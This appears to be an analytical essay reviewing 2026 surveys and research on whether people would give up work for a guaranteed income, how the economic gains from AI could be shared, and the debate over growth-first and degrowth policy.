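For *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), the polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, using quotas for age, gender, education and region. It asked the 7,106 who had jobs whether they would quit for a guaranteed income of 60% of their current salary, keeping benefits such as healthcare and a pension. If they said no, it raised the offer to 70%, then 80%, and so on up to 120%.

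A little over half would quit for 80% of their salary or less, and about three-quarters would quit for 100%. Another 5% held out for 110% or 120%, and 20% refused every offer. Jacobs interprets the answers with a model that comes down to this, with everything measured in money:

income needed to quit = salary + (non-monetary value of the job − non-monetary value of life without it)

The median worker would quit for a guaranteed income of 80% of their salary. On $60,000 that is $48,000, so the part in brackets is −$12,000. Most workers may find purpose and company in their jobs, but not enough to outweigh the hours and the commute. The true figure could be lower, because the lowest offer was 60%, and someone who would have quit for 40% counts as a 60% answer. On the other hand, a guaranteed income is safer than a salary, so some people may be giving up pay for security rather than for free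 time. That would fit the finding that workers who thought AI more likely to replace them would quit for less.

The share of workers who refused every offer was 16% in the UK, 18% in the US and Denmark, and 29% in India, where the online sample consisted mostly of graduates in office jobs. It hardly varied with income (21% of low earners and 22% of high earners). Some may have refused because they expect their pay to rise well above 120% of its current level, but workers under 30, who have the most pay rises ahead of them, asked for the least to quit.

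Jacobs also asked people how important different aspects of work were to them, and sorted 6,224 workers by what they rated highest. "Intrinsic" workers care most about purpose, learning and contributing to society, "transactional" ones about pay and benefits, "community" ones about belonging and company, and "status-driven" ones about recognition.

| Profile | Share of workers | Median income needed to quit | Refuse even 120% | Would volunteer or care for others | Would seek paid work or start a business |
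|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 33% | 90% of salary | 23% | 57% | 46% |
| Transactional | 26% | 80% | 14% | 46% | 39% |
| Community | 23% | 80% | 17% | 51% | 46% |
| Status-driven | 17% | 70% | 17% | 45% | 55% |

The medians include people who refused every offer. Without them, each median is 10 points lower. The last two columns come from a separate question about what people would do if they lost their job and received a basic income. Respondents could choose several activities. Among transactional workers, 79% chose leisure, rest or travel.

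Status-driven workers would leave their jobs for the smallest guaranteed income, which is odd if those jobs give them their standing. Jacobs suggests that they see the income as security while they move to something more prestigious. This can only be part of the reason, because after he adjusted for age, income, occupation and country, workers motivated by the work itself or by community were about as likely as status-driven workers to plan on paid work.

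The profiles matter less than they appear to in the table. With the same adjustments, among workers who accepted an offer, intrinsic workers asked for about 2 percentage points more of their salary than transactional workers. When the calculation includes those who refused, the gap is 4.6 to 5.8 points, or between $2,700 and $3,500 a year on a salary of $60,000. Profile, income, age and the other characteristics together explain only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

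The sorting rule also inflates the share of workers who seem to work for something other than money. Nearly a third of the classified workers gave their top score to two or three categories. Jacobs placed them in whichever of the tied categories fewer workers rate that highly, which was never pay when the tie was at the maximum score. A nurse who rates pay, purpose and learning all "very important" could therefore be classified as intrinsic. The 74% of workers with a non-monetary profile include many people like her.

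Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which builds AI systems and funded the survey. He concludes that a basic income may be necessary but would not fully compensate people for losing their work. That conclusion is not flattering to an AI company, but DeepMind has a stake in how people see job losses from AI, and choices like the tie-breaking rule affect the headline result.

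The survey also can't show why intrinsic workers ask for more money to quit. People who care about purpose may be more attached to their jobs, or people in rewarding jobs may come to care about purpose while people in insecure ones learn to care only about pay. The gap remained when Jacobs took job satisfaction into account, so the second explanation is less likely to account for all of it. The link between fearing AI and asking for less money to quit is also ambiguous, since general pessimism could cause both.

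The survey's offer was hypothetical, and Jacobs worries that people overstate their attachment to work when they give up no money by refusing. Studies of lottery winners suggest that people may instead understate it. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by four Google DeepMind researchers, reports that 85% to 89% of winners in American and Swedish studies kept working. The average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study, too little to replace most people's pay until retirement, but $7.2 million in one of the American studies. Many Swedish winners used the money to work fewer hours or take a few weeks of unpaid leave. If three-quarters of workers would leave for their full salary, more of the American winners should have quit. Surveys may miss how many people would rather work less than stop working.

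### A society of jobs or a society of income

People lean the other way when the question is about society. In a 2026 survey on sharing wealth from AI, 1,041 people in 64 countries chose between two futures in which AI handles most tasks. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 52% preferred a "Guaranteed Jobs Society", with shorter hours and better conditions, and 39% a "Guaranteed Income Society", where work is no longer central. The jobs option led clearly in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America, but only by 47% to 41% in North America. People in financial difficulty also preferred jobs, except those who disliked their current job, who split about evenly.

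The respondents came from Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and two-thirds were under 35, so the poll was not representative. It averaged only about 16 respondents per country, so even the regional figures are rough.

Respondents wrote down their reasons and voted on one another's. About 60% agreed with statements that work gives people purpose, stability and social connection. Similar shares agreed with supporters of a guaranteed income that it would let people do meaningful things without having to work to survive. The two sides seem to value much the same things but to disagree about whether people need a job to get them. Respondents were far more divided over warnings about idleness. 10% of Buddhist participants and 75% of Indonesians agreed that a guaranteed income would lead to laziness and corruption.

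Only 27% of respondents said their current job met their own definition of a good one, although 67% said it made a meaningful contribution to the world. Those who chose the society of jobs may therefore have been choosing the shorter hours and better conditions that came with it, rather than the kind of work they already had.

American polls point the same way. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 Americans what the government should prioritise to protect people from job losses caused by AI (*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 2026). Of these, 54% chose new, well-paid jobs, 17% chose direct income support and 15% wanted no intervention. The same firm had earlier asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world where robots and AI do almost all paid work. They preferred a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income, although the middle-aged were more evenly split and consistent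 Democratic voters leaned towards the basic income (Ramamurti, *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*). Chan and colleagues report that 67% of respondents in that earlier poll said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

### Why quit your own job but keep everyone else's?

Most workers in Jacobs's survey would give up their job for a guaranteed income, while people in the other surveys prefer a society that keeps jobs. Differences between the samples don't explain much of this contrast. The Global Dialogues respondents were young, but young people in Jacobs's survey were the most willing to quit, so age doesn't explain the preference for jobs. The contrast also appears within the US, where 82% of workers would quit for 120% of their salary or less, but Americans in the Blue Rose Research poll chose jobs over income by three to one.

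The wording of the questions probably explains more. Blue Rose Research compared "good-paying jobs" with money for "basic needs", so the option with work also offered more money. Jacobs offered people most or all of their salary, and the Global Dialogues question offered improved jobs. A fairer test would hold income and conditions constant, for example by offering everyone a choice between $4,000 a month for 25 hours of work a week and $4,000 a month for no work.

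The questions also differ in what people would give up, since someone can quit a job and keep working. Across the four profiles, about 46% of workers would look for paid work or start a business if they lost their job and had a basic income. A clerk who takes the guaranteed income and opens a bakery, for example, has left her job but still needs suppliers and staff who work, and she may want the pride of earning money from something she is good at. She can accept the income for herself and still reject a society in which work is no longer central.

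Some people may trust themselves with a guaranteed income but not their neighbours. Some Global Dialogues respondents predicted that other people would turn to drink, drugs or gaming. The American Enterprise Institute's *Americans Still Believe in Work. The AI Crowd Hasn't Gotten the Memo* reports that 75% of US adults favour making non-disabled people work, or look for work, to receive welfare. They may fear idleness, but they may also think it unfair to live on other people's taxes, a concern that would weaken if the money came from AI instead. None of these surveys asked the same people how they would use a guaranteed income and how they think others would, which is the obvious way to measure how much distrust matters.

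Work is also something people share. If one person leaves an office of fifty, the other forty-nine keep their colleagues and routine, but if all fifty leave, none of them has an office to go back to. Each of them could therefore sensibly take the money and still vote against offering it to everybody. This is a plausible reason for the gap, but no survey has isolated it.

Dependence on the state may matter as well. Jacobs asked people to take the income as guaranteed, but someone judging a whole society may wonder who guarantees it. Chan and colleagues point to the Gulf states, where governments had long provided secure public jobs and generous subsidies. After oil prices fell, some of these governments cut subsidies and often met objections with repression. People who live on government payments have little bargaining power if the payments shrink, and they can't easily return to work if their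 old jobs are gone.

### What unemployment costs beyond the lost pay

Economists can estimate what people lose besides income when they lose a job. Suppose people rate their lives 7 out of 10 while employed and 6 after losing their job, and that the same fall in income lowers the rating by 0.3 among people who keep working. The remaining 0.7 is the non-monetary loss. *New measures of the costs of unemployment* uses two large American surveys and finds that the non-monetary loss is several times the loss from lower income. *Unemployment and happiness* also concludes that the non-monetary loss is larger, and gives failure to conform to a social norm of working as one of the main reasons.

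Unemployment also affects people who still have jobs. According to *New measures of the costs of unemployment*, a one-percentage-point rise in the local unemployment rate lowers their wellbeing by about as much as a 4% fall in household income, partly because they feel less secure. Compensating only displaced workers would not address this loss.

These comparisons can mislead because people who are already depressed or ill are more likely to lose their jobs. Studying factory closures reduces this problem, since everyone loses their job whatever their health. Chan and colleagues cite a Danish study of closures in which the risk of death was 79% higher in the year of the job loss and still 11% higher twenty years later, despite Denmark's strong welfare system. But *Unemployment and health* (2023), which pooled earlier research, found only a small negative effect on average. The effect was strongest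 for mental health and smaller in studies that tried to rule out poor health as a cause of job loss.

Estimates of the harm from unemployment also depend on whether researchers measure life satisfaction or daily mood. Chan and colleagues report that unemployed people rate their lives much lower than employed people do, but that some research finds little difference in their mood over an ordinary day, because they spend more of it on leisure and less on work they don't enjoy. So a worker who loses a dull job to AI might have more pleasant days and still think her life is going worse. Whether that counts as a loss depends on which she cares about more.

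Evidence is mixed on whether money offsets the harm of unemployment. *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment*, an older analysis of many studies, found that the size of unemployment benefits did not change the link between joblessness and mental health. More recent work in Chan and colleagues' review found that more generous benefits in US states reduced unemployment's effect on suicide. It also found that factory closures raised depression nearly four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets. Cultural attitudes to work also differ between the US and Europe, so benefits may not explain the whole difference.

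A cleaner test pays people the same amount with and without work. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. One group walked around their part of the camp recording what their neighbours were doing, for about two and a half hours a day, three days a week, over two months. A second group received the same money just for answering a weekly survey, and a third received only a small fee. Compared with the third group, paid work raised an index of mental wellbeing by 0.21 units. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. At the end, 69% of the workers were willing to work another week for nothing, and most of those would choose the unpaid work over an easier activity that paid about $2.50.

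The work itself therefore helped more than the money, at least over two months. The clearest change was that workers felt more valuable to their families, and the researchers found little sign that company or serving the community explained the gain. They warn against applying the result elsewhere, because the refugees could not legally work and spent about eight hours a day napping, sitting idle or otherwise at leisure. The job was also light and part-time. An office worker with friends and hobbies has more to do with a free day, and a full-time job takes up far more of her week, so the comparison between work and cash could be different for her.

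### Can people find meaning without a job?

One objection is that unemployed people and refugees want work and can't get it, whereas people in a rich, automated economy could learn to live well without it. Retirement is the closest comparison, since millions of people stop working every year and live on income that doesn't depend on a job. Chan and colleagues report that over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In a study that followed people through retirement, about 70% saw little change in wellbeing, about 25% got worse and then recovered, and about 5% improved. The study found no group with a lasting decline, but it covered only people who lived for roughly eight years after retiring.

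However, most of these people chose to stop working. Between 20% and 30% of workers say they were forced into retirement, by illness or a layoff for example, and their wellbeing falls much as it does among the unemployed. Choice also matters outside retirement. In a study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worse than any other group, including those who worked mainly for money and would rather have been at home. A layoff caused by AI would resemble forced retirement, even if the worker still received full pay. The workers in Jacobs's study could turn the money down, so his figures may understate how much people would need if they had no choice.

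Some of the harm of unemployment seems to come from the label "unemployed" more than from missing work. When jobless Germans reached retirement age, their life satisfaction rose significantly, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found a 23% fall in depression when people passed the early retirement age. Neither group had gained work or money, but others no longer expected them to have a job.

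If so, the harm might shrink once not working became normal. Chan and colleagues cite British research in which unemployment hurt people less when their partner, others in their household or many people in their region were also out of work. This weakens the case for keeping jobs just to protect wellbeing, but only if AI displaces nearly everyone. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expect 55% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050 even under rapid AI progress. With that many still working, those without jobs would probably still be expected to work.

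Other activities can replace some of what a job provides. Older people who volunteer for one or two hours a week tend to have higher life satisfaction, a stronger sense of purpose and better health, and those with hobbies tend to have better mental health. Healthier and happier people may be more likely to volunteer, so volunteering may explain only part of the difference. The results for looking after other people are more mixed. Grandparents who babysit now and then tend to have better mental health, while those who are the main carers are often worse off.

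Retirement also has downsides that life satisfaction doesn't capture. Comparisons between countries with different pension rules suggest that retiring early worsens memory and other mental abilities. Retirees' sense of purpose also falls slightly on average, but it often rises among those who leave physically demanding jobs with little autonomy. If AI and robots took over their jobs, a surgeon could therefore lose more sense of purpose than a warehouse worker.

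Governments could instead provide the work through a job guarantee, as some post-growth writers propose. In Arab countries, public employees report being happier than private ones, though their jobs have also offered better pay, more security and lighter workloads. During the Great Depression, the US government's Civilian Conservation Corps employed young men on environmental projects. Participants lived about a year longer and earned 4.6% more over their lifetimes. The program provided real jobs when the economy lacked them. A job that a machine could do better, and that exists only to keep people busy, might not make them feel as useful.

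Evidence from retirement is least informative about how young people would fare without work. Retirees have had a career, and many people see their leisure as earned, but neither is true of a 23-year-old who never gets a first job. Chan and colleagues report that unemployment early in life may cause especially severe psychological harm, which sometimes lasts after people find work. In the American payroll data, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen specifically among workers under 26.

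## Would people accept disruption if the gains were shared?

Money may not make up for everything people lose with a job, as Jacobs argues, but it can replace their pay, and a country that grows richer through AI has more money for this. Suppose AI adds $15,000 a year to the incomes of half the workforce and takes $5,000 from the other half. If each winner pays $6,000 to a loser, the winners are still $9,000 ahead and the losers are $1,000 ahead. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reaches a similar result in a formal model. In the model, AI lowers the wages of the workers it replaces but raises total output, so redistribution can leave every group better off. The model assumes that taxes don't change how much people work. Real taxes can discourage work and investment, which would leave less to share.

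The government also has to collect the money. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) models how much of the profit from AI a state must capture to afford broad transfers. In the model, raising the public's share from a low level to about a third can help fund transfers as much as a substantial advance in AI's abilities. Moving from there to full nationalisation adds less, especially if AI is expensive to run or to keep safe.

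So growth and fairness need not conflict in principle, but a lot depends on whether voters want such transfers and whether the people who expect to lose out believe they would get them.

### Retraining, jobs or a guaranteed income

Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists and the public about six policies for the United States, each with a stated funding source. The table shows the share of each group who would adopt each policy with at most minor changes.

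| Policy | Source of money | Economists | AI specialists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining: up to $25,000 a year for two years, for people who lose jobs in industries at high risk of automation | 0.5% payroll tax | 72% | 69% | 79% |
| Unemployment pay: 75% of the old salary for up to 18 months, for the same people | Higher payroll tax on employers | 62% | 56% | 64% |
| Guaranteed income: $1,000 a month for every adult citizen | 15% value-added tax (VAT) | 37% | 35% | 48% |
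| Job guarantee: a public job at $15 an hour or more for any adult who wants one | 0.5% VAT | 14% | 35% | 57% |
| Computing tax: cheques for consumers | $50 per megawatt-hour on the largest AI users of electricity | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| Faster AI: 0.4% of GDP a year in federal spending on AI | 0.7% VAT | 56% | 35% | 45% |

Retraining is the most popular policy in every group, as it was in the four countries that Magistro and colleagues surveyed. The widest gap is over the job guarantee, which 57% of the public support and 57% of economists oppose. The two groups largely agree on what it would do. Economists expected it to bring more people into the labour force by 2030 than any of the other policies and to have no effect on growth. The public's forecasts were only slightly more favourable. The two groups probably disagree instead about whether such jobs are worth paying for. Several economists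 called the jobs unproductive, and one wrote of "expensive make-work".

The job guarantee may also have looked cheap. Karger and colleagues estimate that the AI spending would cost about $120 billion a year, funded by a 0.7% VAT. By the same ratio, the job guarantee's 0.5% VAT would raise around $86 billion, enough to pay about 2.7 million full-time workers $15 an hour, before benefits and materials. The public expected the guarantee to raise labour force participation by two percentage points, or about 5.5 million people. Support might fall if the tax had to rise to cover them all. The guaranteed income came with a much more noticeable 15% VAT, which may be one reason it was less popular.

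The public sample was also small, with 401 people from an online panel, and the researchers did not weight their answers to match the population. Although 48% of the sample supported a guaranteed income, national support could easily be a majority or a clear minority.

Some evidence supports targeted help. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive of an American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade. The programme shortened unemployment by nearly four months on average, raised participants' total earnings by more than $18,000, and paid for itself. But retraining only works if there are jobs to retrain for, and some of the economists doubted that workers could learn new skills as fast as AI would advance in the rapid scenario.

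### Services from the state, cash from a fund

The Collective Intelligence Project asked the 1,041 people in its Global Dialogues survey what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs. Free public services, such as healthcare, education, transport and housing, came first with 57%, and direct cash came last with 10%. The answers varied little between regions and income groups. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent directly to people, and only 9% chose government grants or better public services.

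The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to deliver them. In the same survey, 27% trusted their government to do what is right and 56% distrusted it. Almost half named corruption as a concern about an AI wealth fund, and about a third named government interference. Distrust is a plausible explanation, but someone could also want a good local hospital and doubt that a worldwide fund could run one. The survey data are public, so researchers could test the idea by checking whether people who trust their government were less keen on cash from the fund.

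The most common reason respondents gave for sharing AI's benefits was that AI is a product of shared human knowledge (46%). Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13% said companies had trained AI on people's personal data without their consent. Compensation was the most common reason in the Middle East and North Africa (50%) and, narrowly, in Europe.

Why people support the payments matters for policy. Those who see them as compensation would pay people harmed by AI until they recovered, while those who see AI as a common inheritance would pay everyone, including people whose jobs are safe. Among respondents, 64% would go beyond compensation, wanting a fund to start with the poorest regions even if AI had not caused their poverty.

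Recent American proposals differ in the same way. While running for Congress, Alex Bores proposed an "AI dividend" that would act as insurance for workers facing job loss. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give Americans an automatic stake in AI companies, whether or not they had lost anything. Growiec and colleagues describe a similar scheme, in which a fund invests in AI companies and pays the returns to the population, as a variant of basic income. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites the Alaska Permanent Fund as a precedent. That fund invests part of the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend, typically between $1,000 and $2,000.

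A fund would take a long time to replace anyone's salary. If it earned 4% a year after inflation, it would need $300,000 per person to pay each $1,000 a month. For all American adults, that is more than $70 trillion, over twice the country's yearly GDP. Taxing AI's electricity use would bring in money sooner, but not much. Economists expect AI to use 4% of American electricity in 2030. At today's total consumption of roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours, the $50 tax per megawatt-hour would raise at most $8 billion a year, or about $30 per adult.

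Governments also have to choose between paying people now and saving for later. In the model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), inequality is lowest when the state pays out its tax revenue immediately, but then it saves nothing. Putting the money in a fund gives the public a lasting stake in the automated economy but reduces inequality less in the near term. A 55-year-old who has just lost her job would probably want the payments now, while her children might be better off with the fund.

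### Do people expect to get a share?

Most Americans doubt the promise that AI will benefit everyone. On 10 March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 2,716 Americans how much they trusted two statements by leaders in government and the technology industry. Of those surveyed, 36% trusted the claim that AI will create "economic productivity that benefits everyone" and 56% did not. Fewer trusted the claim that AI will not cause widespread job losses (26%, against 67% who did not).

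Both questions attributed the claims to leaders, so the answers may reflect distrust of those leaders as much as of the forecasts. People may also believe that AI will raise productivity but doubt that everyone will benefit. That reading fits the Axios poll in which Americans expected growth without jobs. Common Dreams reported that a poll by Ipsos and the think tank Groundwork Collaborative found only a third of American workers expect AI to improve their jobs.

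Even among Americans open to AI, more think it benefits shareholders (72%) than workers (32%), according to Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026). The Harris Poll surveyed 1,000 American adults for the report in April, all of whom used AI or had some interest in it. This screening excluded about a fifth of the people approached, who were probably the most hostile to AI.

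Just Capital also asked 105 company leaders and about 100 investors how firms should use the profits from AI. Each respondent chose three priorities. The public most often chose reinvesting in the workforce (63%) and lower prices (57%), while company leaders chose research and development (72%) and returns to shareholders (54%). Investors were closer to the public on reinvesting in the workforce, which 67% chose. The public was also more likely than company leaders to think that spending on displaced workers should exceed 5% of a company's AI investment (58% compared with 17%).

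Company leaders' priorities have moved somewhat closer to the public's. The share of leaders who put lower prices among their priorities rose from 29% to 40% between January and April, though the samples are small enough that part of the rise could be chance. Cheaper products did more than anything else to make automation seem fair in Magistro and colleagues' experiment. About two-thirds of the public consider advance notice of AI-related job cuts critical, but only 27% of leaders say their company gives it. Just Capital says this is because most firms have not yet cut enough jobs to need such programmes, and only 19% of the leaders reported significant cuts.

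People who doubt that firms will share the gains voluntarily could still expect the government to make them, and many want it to. In another Blue Rose Research survey in March, 58% of Americans said the government should help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits. Only 20% preferred giving companies incentives to keep innovating, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Half of Trump voters chose help for workers. When asked who should pay for a programme to protect workers, 49% preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI and 27% a tax on fortunes above $50 million. Under all of these options someone else would pay, so the answers don't show how much respondents would pay themselves. Karger and colleagues' policies are a tougher test, because everyone pays VAT.

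But few people expect the government to act soon. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the public's median estimates of the chance that the US would adopt each policy by the end of 2026 were 20% for retraining, 15% for better unemployment pay, 10% for a job guarantee and 5% for a guaranteed income. Economists put the job guarantee and the guaranteed income below 1%. The deadline was about a year away at most, so respondents could still expect action in the 2030s. Some thought that rapid AI progress would make a guaranteed income inevitable.

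Doubts like these make promised support worth less to workers. Unemployment pay at 75% of a $60,000 salary for 18 months comes to $67,500. A worker who thinks there is a 15% chance that the benefit will exist when she needs it should value it at about $10,000, while losing her job would cost her $90,000 in pay over those 18 months.

### Would a promise of compensation change minds?

No published experiment seems to have promised compensation to a random group of people and then measured whether they became more willing to accept AI. Majority support for sharing the gains doesn't show that sharing them would make people accept disruption, since people can want a share of the money and still want AI to slow down. Most experiments on AI and policy vary what people read about AI's effects, including work by Magistro and colleagues and the trials described by Bottan and Preuss and in *Generative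 AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*.

Some existing experiments include a promise to protect workers. Battiston and colleagues, for example, tested a balanced speech that offered both to promote AI and to protect workers. It raised support for innovation tax credits about as much as their optimistic speech did, so the promise of protection may have added little.

Blue Rose Research has tested more than 1,000 political videos in survey experiments, including some with far more generous promises. In one script, anyone who loses a job to AI is guaranteed a new one, with their income protected up to $250,000, and companies and billionaires who profit from AI pay for it. Populist videos about AI raised support for the Democrats more than videos on other topics did. This suggests the message wins votes, but the firm didn't measure support for AI. The script also predicts that AI will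 eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, so it could easily make viewers like AI less.

Research on data centres comes closer to measuring whether people would accept disruption in return for a benefit. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, describes an experiment to find out which kinds of local investment Americans would prefer from developers. It randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions and asked for their views before and after. The institute also asked more than 3,200 adults how much money they would want in return for their support. Its *Data Center Opinion Project* reports that 65% opposed having a data centre in their area. Among people who didn't support one, the median price was $10,000, and 22% would require more than $1 million.

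Money might win over many opponents of a data centre, but a sizeable minority would refuse almost any amount. These prices are hypothetical and apply to a building nearby, with its noise and its demand for water and power, so people might ask for more or less to accept AI in their workplace. Still, the institute's researchers concluded from another experiment, which compared data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear power plants, that people's opinions of data centres partly reflect their opinions of the AI industry as a whole.

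Some workers also resist compensation for lost work. *On Paying Workers to Stop Working* reports three survey experiments with more than 7,500 Americans on "wage buyouts", in which workers receive money to give up their jobs. A sizeable share of workers resisted, even at full pay. Workers were more willing to halve their hours than to stop working altogether. If that holds for AI, a government might win more consent by using the gains to shorten the working week than by paying displaced workers to stay at home.

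## Why do some argue that AI policy should put growth first?

Growth-first thinkers argue that governments can share only the gains that AI actually produces, so policy should give priority to making those gains large. Most of their arguments predate ChatGPT and concern economic growth in general. Applying them to AI requires further assumptions about who would receive the new income and what dangers would come with it.

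### Compounding and future people

The economist Tyler Cowen gives growth an especially high moral standing in his book *Stubborn Attachments*. Cowen (2019), in *The Case for the Longer Term*, summarises the argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Life in a much richer society is better for virtually everyone. Denmark today, for example, is a much better place to live than Denmark in 1930.
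2. Small differences in growth eventually produce much richer societies. An extra two percentage points a year triples income in about 55 years.
3. People's wellbeing does not matter less because they live in the future.
4. Governments should therefore aim for the highest growth they can sustain without violating basic human rights.

Most policies help some people and hurt others, and there is no agreed way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Cowen argues that this weighing becomes easy if one policy leads to a society three times as rich, because nearly everybody living there is better off. But his argument leaves out people who are harmed along the way, such as a clerk who loses her job in year three.

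The premise about future people matters because economists usually give distant benefits less weight. Suppose a life counted 1% less for each year of delay. One life in Cleopatra's time, about 2,000 years ago, would then have outweighed more than 400 million lives today. Quillette's *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) quotes an example by Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a 21-year-old must die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted more dessert.

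Cowen's measure of growth, "Wealth Plus", counts leisure and a sustainable environment as well as GDP. He supports redistribution that helps growth, such as programmes against malnutrition, and opposes it where it slows growth. That test would allow retraining that pays for itself but not a computing tax that held back useful AI.

Joshua Kim of Dartmouth College raised a good objection in *About this Issue*, Cato Unbound's symposium on the book. He calculated that even with growth below 2% a year, American GDP per person would rise from about $60,000 to nearly $90,000 by 2050. Since our grandchildren will be much richer than us anyway, he argued, we could spend more on community colleges or raise the minimum wage now. Cowen replied that wise spending on education also raises growth, so the conflict is smaller than Kim thinks. That reply doesn't cover help for people who will never repay it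 through higher output, such as a 62-year-old whose job AI has taken over. Cowen would spend much less on the elderly and much more on the young.

In the same symposium, the philosopher Agnes Callard objected that nobody can picture lives a thousand years away well enough to act on their behalf. Cowen recommends investing in good institutions, which would help in many possible futures. He thinks the weakest point of his case is that progress may not last, because temporary gains don't compound. Cato Institute's *Stubborn Attachments* adds that people won't agree on what belongs in Wealth Plus. Survey evidence supports this. Lara and Shores found that Americans differ widely in how much income they would give up for equality.

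### Growth and tolerance

The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman, author of *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, argues that growth makes people more generous. His argument doesn't rely on benefits to future people or on the pleasures of higher income. In *Economic Growth and the Moral Society*, he grants that critics are "mostly right" that higher incomes alone don't make people happier, because people get used to what they have. He thinks the same tendency explains why growth matters. People who are doing better than before feel less need to do better than their neighbours, and so become more willing to accept immigrants, help the poor and support democracy. When living standards stagnate, they become less generous. On his account, rich countries therefore still need growth, even if they already have enough goods.

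Friedman (2005), in *The Moral Case for Growth*, supports this with American history. The median family's income barely outpaced inflation from the early 1970s to the early 1990s. In those years, hostility to immigrants grew, the country retreated from affirmative action, and anti-government militias flourished. Much of this eased when incomes rose again in the late 1990s.

Many other things also changed in those decades, and Friedman accepts that social changes have several causes. He names China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia as exceptions to the link between growth and democracy. In 2005 he predicted that continued growth would probably bring Chinese citizens more political freedom, but China has become much richer since then and is still a one-party state. His argument is therefore more convincing as a warning about stagnation in democracies than as a claim that growth creates democracy.

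Friedman defines growth as a rising standard of living for the clear majority of citizens, so AI could raise GDP quickly without meeting his definition. In the economists' forecasts, GDP grows quickly under rapid AI progress, but median household income rises only about 0.8% a year to 2050, compared with 0.5% under slow progress. The 0.8% rate is closer to the stagnation Friedman blames for intolerance than to the post-war boom he wants to repeat.

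### Changing the direction of growth

In *We Must Change the Nature of Growth* (2024), an article drawn from his book *Growth: A Reckoning*, Daniel Susskind, an economist at King's College London, blames growth for damaging the climate, widening inequality, threatening work and breaking up communities. He still wants more of it, for three reasons. Growth has accompanied huge improvements in human life, including a fall in extreme poverty from eight people in ten in 1820 to one in ten today. It comes from new ideas about how to use resources rather than from using more of them, so it can continue on a finite planet. And governments can influence which ideas people pursue.

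Susskind's example is British climate policy. In 2008, Nicholas Stern estimated that cutting emissions by 80% would cost 2% of GDP. By 2020, the government's climate advisers put the cost of eliminating them at 0.5%. Susskind credits two decades of taxes, subsidies and rules that made clean technology worth inventing. If the same approach worked for AI, governments could encourage uses that help people discover things and discourage uses that mainly replace workers. He also sees no general conflict between growth and equality. He argues that the US could have four times as much innovation if women, minorities and children from poor families invented at the same rate as white men from rich ones.

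Timothée Parrique, an economist at the University of Lausanne who advocates degrowth, thinks this proves too little. In *A response to Daniel Susskind*, Parrique (2025) points out that cheaper solar panels don't stop deforestation or plastic pollution, and that electricity supplies only about a fifth of the energy people use. He argues that endless growth may be possible in theory, but countries need to reduce environmental damage within years, not millennia. He also argues that the risks are lopsided. If he is wrong, countries can start growing again, but if Susskind is wrong, "it will cost us the biosphere".

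Growth can do irreversible damage, as when a species dies out, but so can slower growth, since someone who dies before researchers find a cure doesn't benefit when growth resumes. Susskind argues against degrowth by warning that freezing world GDP per person would mean either leaving 800 million people in extreme poverty or sharply cutting everyone else's income. This doesn't fully answer Parrique, who wants only rich, high-consuming countries to shrink their economies. A better reply would be that poor countries use medicines and technologies that rich countries develop, so slower growth in rich countries could hurt them too.

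### Is growth still worth having in rich countries?

The argument reached a wider audience in June 2026, after Thomas Piketty and colleagues proposed limiting growth per person in the West to between 0 and 0.5% a year. The Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch (2026) rejected the idea in *The shrinking arguments for degrowth*, arguing that growth now goes along with less pollution, less poverty, higher pay and greater wellbeing. In *A response to the Financial Times*, Parrique (2026) went through the studies behind each claim.

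Parrique's argument on the environment is stronger than Burn-Murdoch's. The main study Burn-Murdoch cites found that rich countries had reduced five of nine environmental pressures while growing, including carbon dioxide emissions, but their material and energy use had not clearly fallen. Some of the improvements had unwelcome causes, such as farming moving abroad and fish stocks running out. Rich countries' carbon emissions fell by about 0.8% a year over the past decade, while limiting warming to 1.5°C requires global emissions to fall ten times faster. Growth and lower emissions can coexist, but the claim that pollution is "falling worldwide" goes too far.

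On poverty, Burn-Murdoch relies on research by David Dollar and Aart Kraay, who found that the incomes of the poorest fifth rise in step with the average. Parrique objects that this shows only that growth leaves the poor's share of income unchanged. But if their share stays the same while average income rises by 20%, their incomes also rise by 20%, and some of them will cross any fixed poverty line. Parrique's argument that growth is not the only way to help the poor is stronger. He cites the Indian state of Kerala, which achieved the country's lowest infant mortality despite decades of relative poverty.

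He also cites work by Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel, who argue that the rise of capitalism made most people's lives worse. In *More on Degrowth*, Koyama (2026) calls one of their main articles an effective polemic rather than serious scholarship. Koyama is not neutral, because he co-wrote a book that makes the claim Sullivan and Hickel attack. For AI, the dispute about past centuries matters less than whether the pattern Dollar and Kraay found would continue. That pattern comes from economies where most people earned their income by working, and AI could change that.

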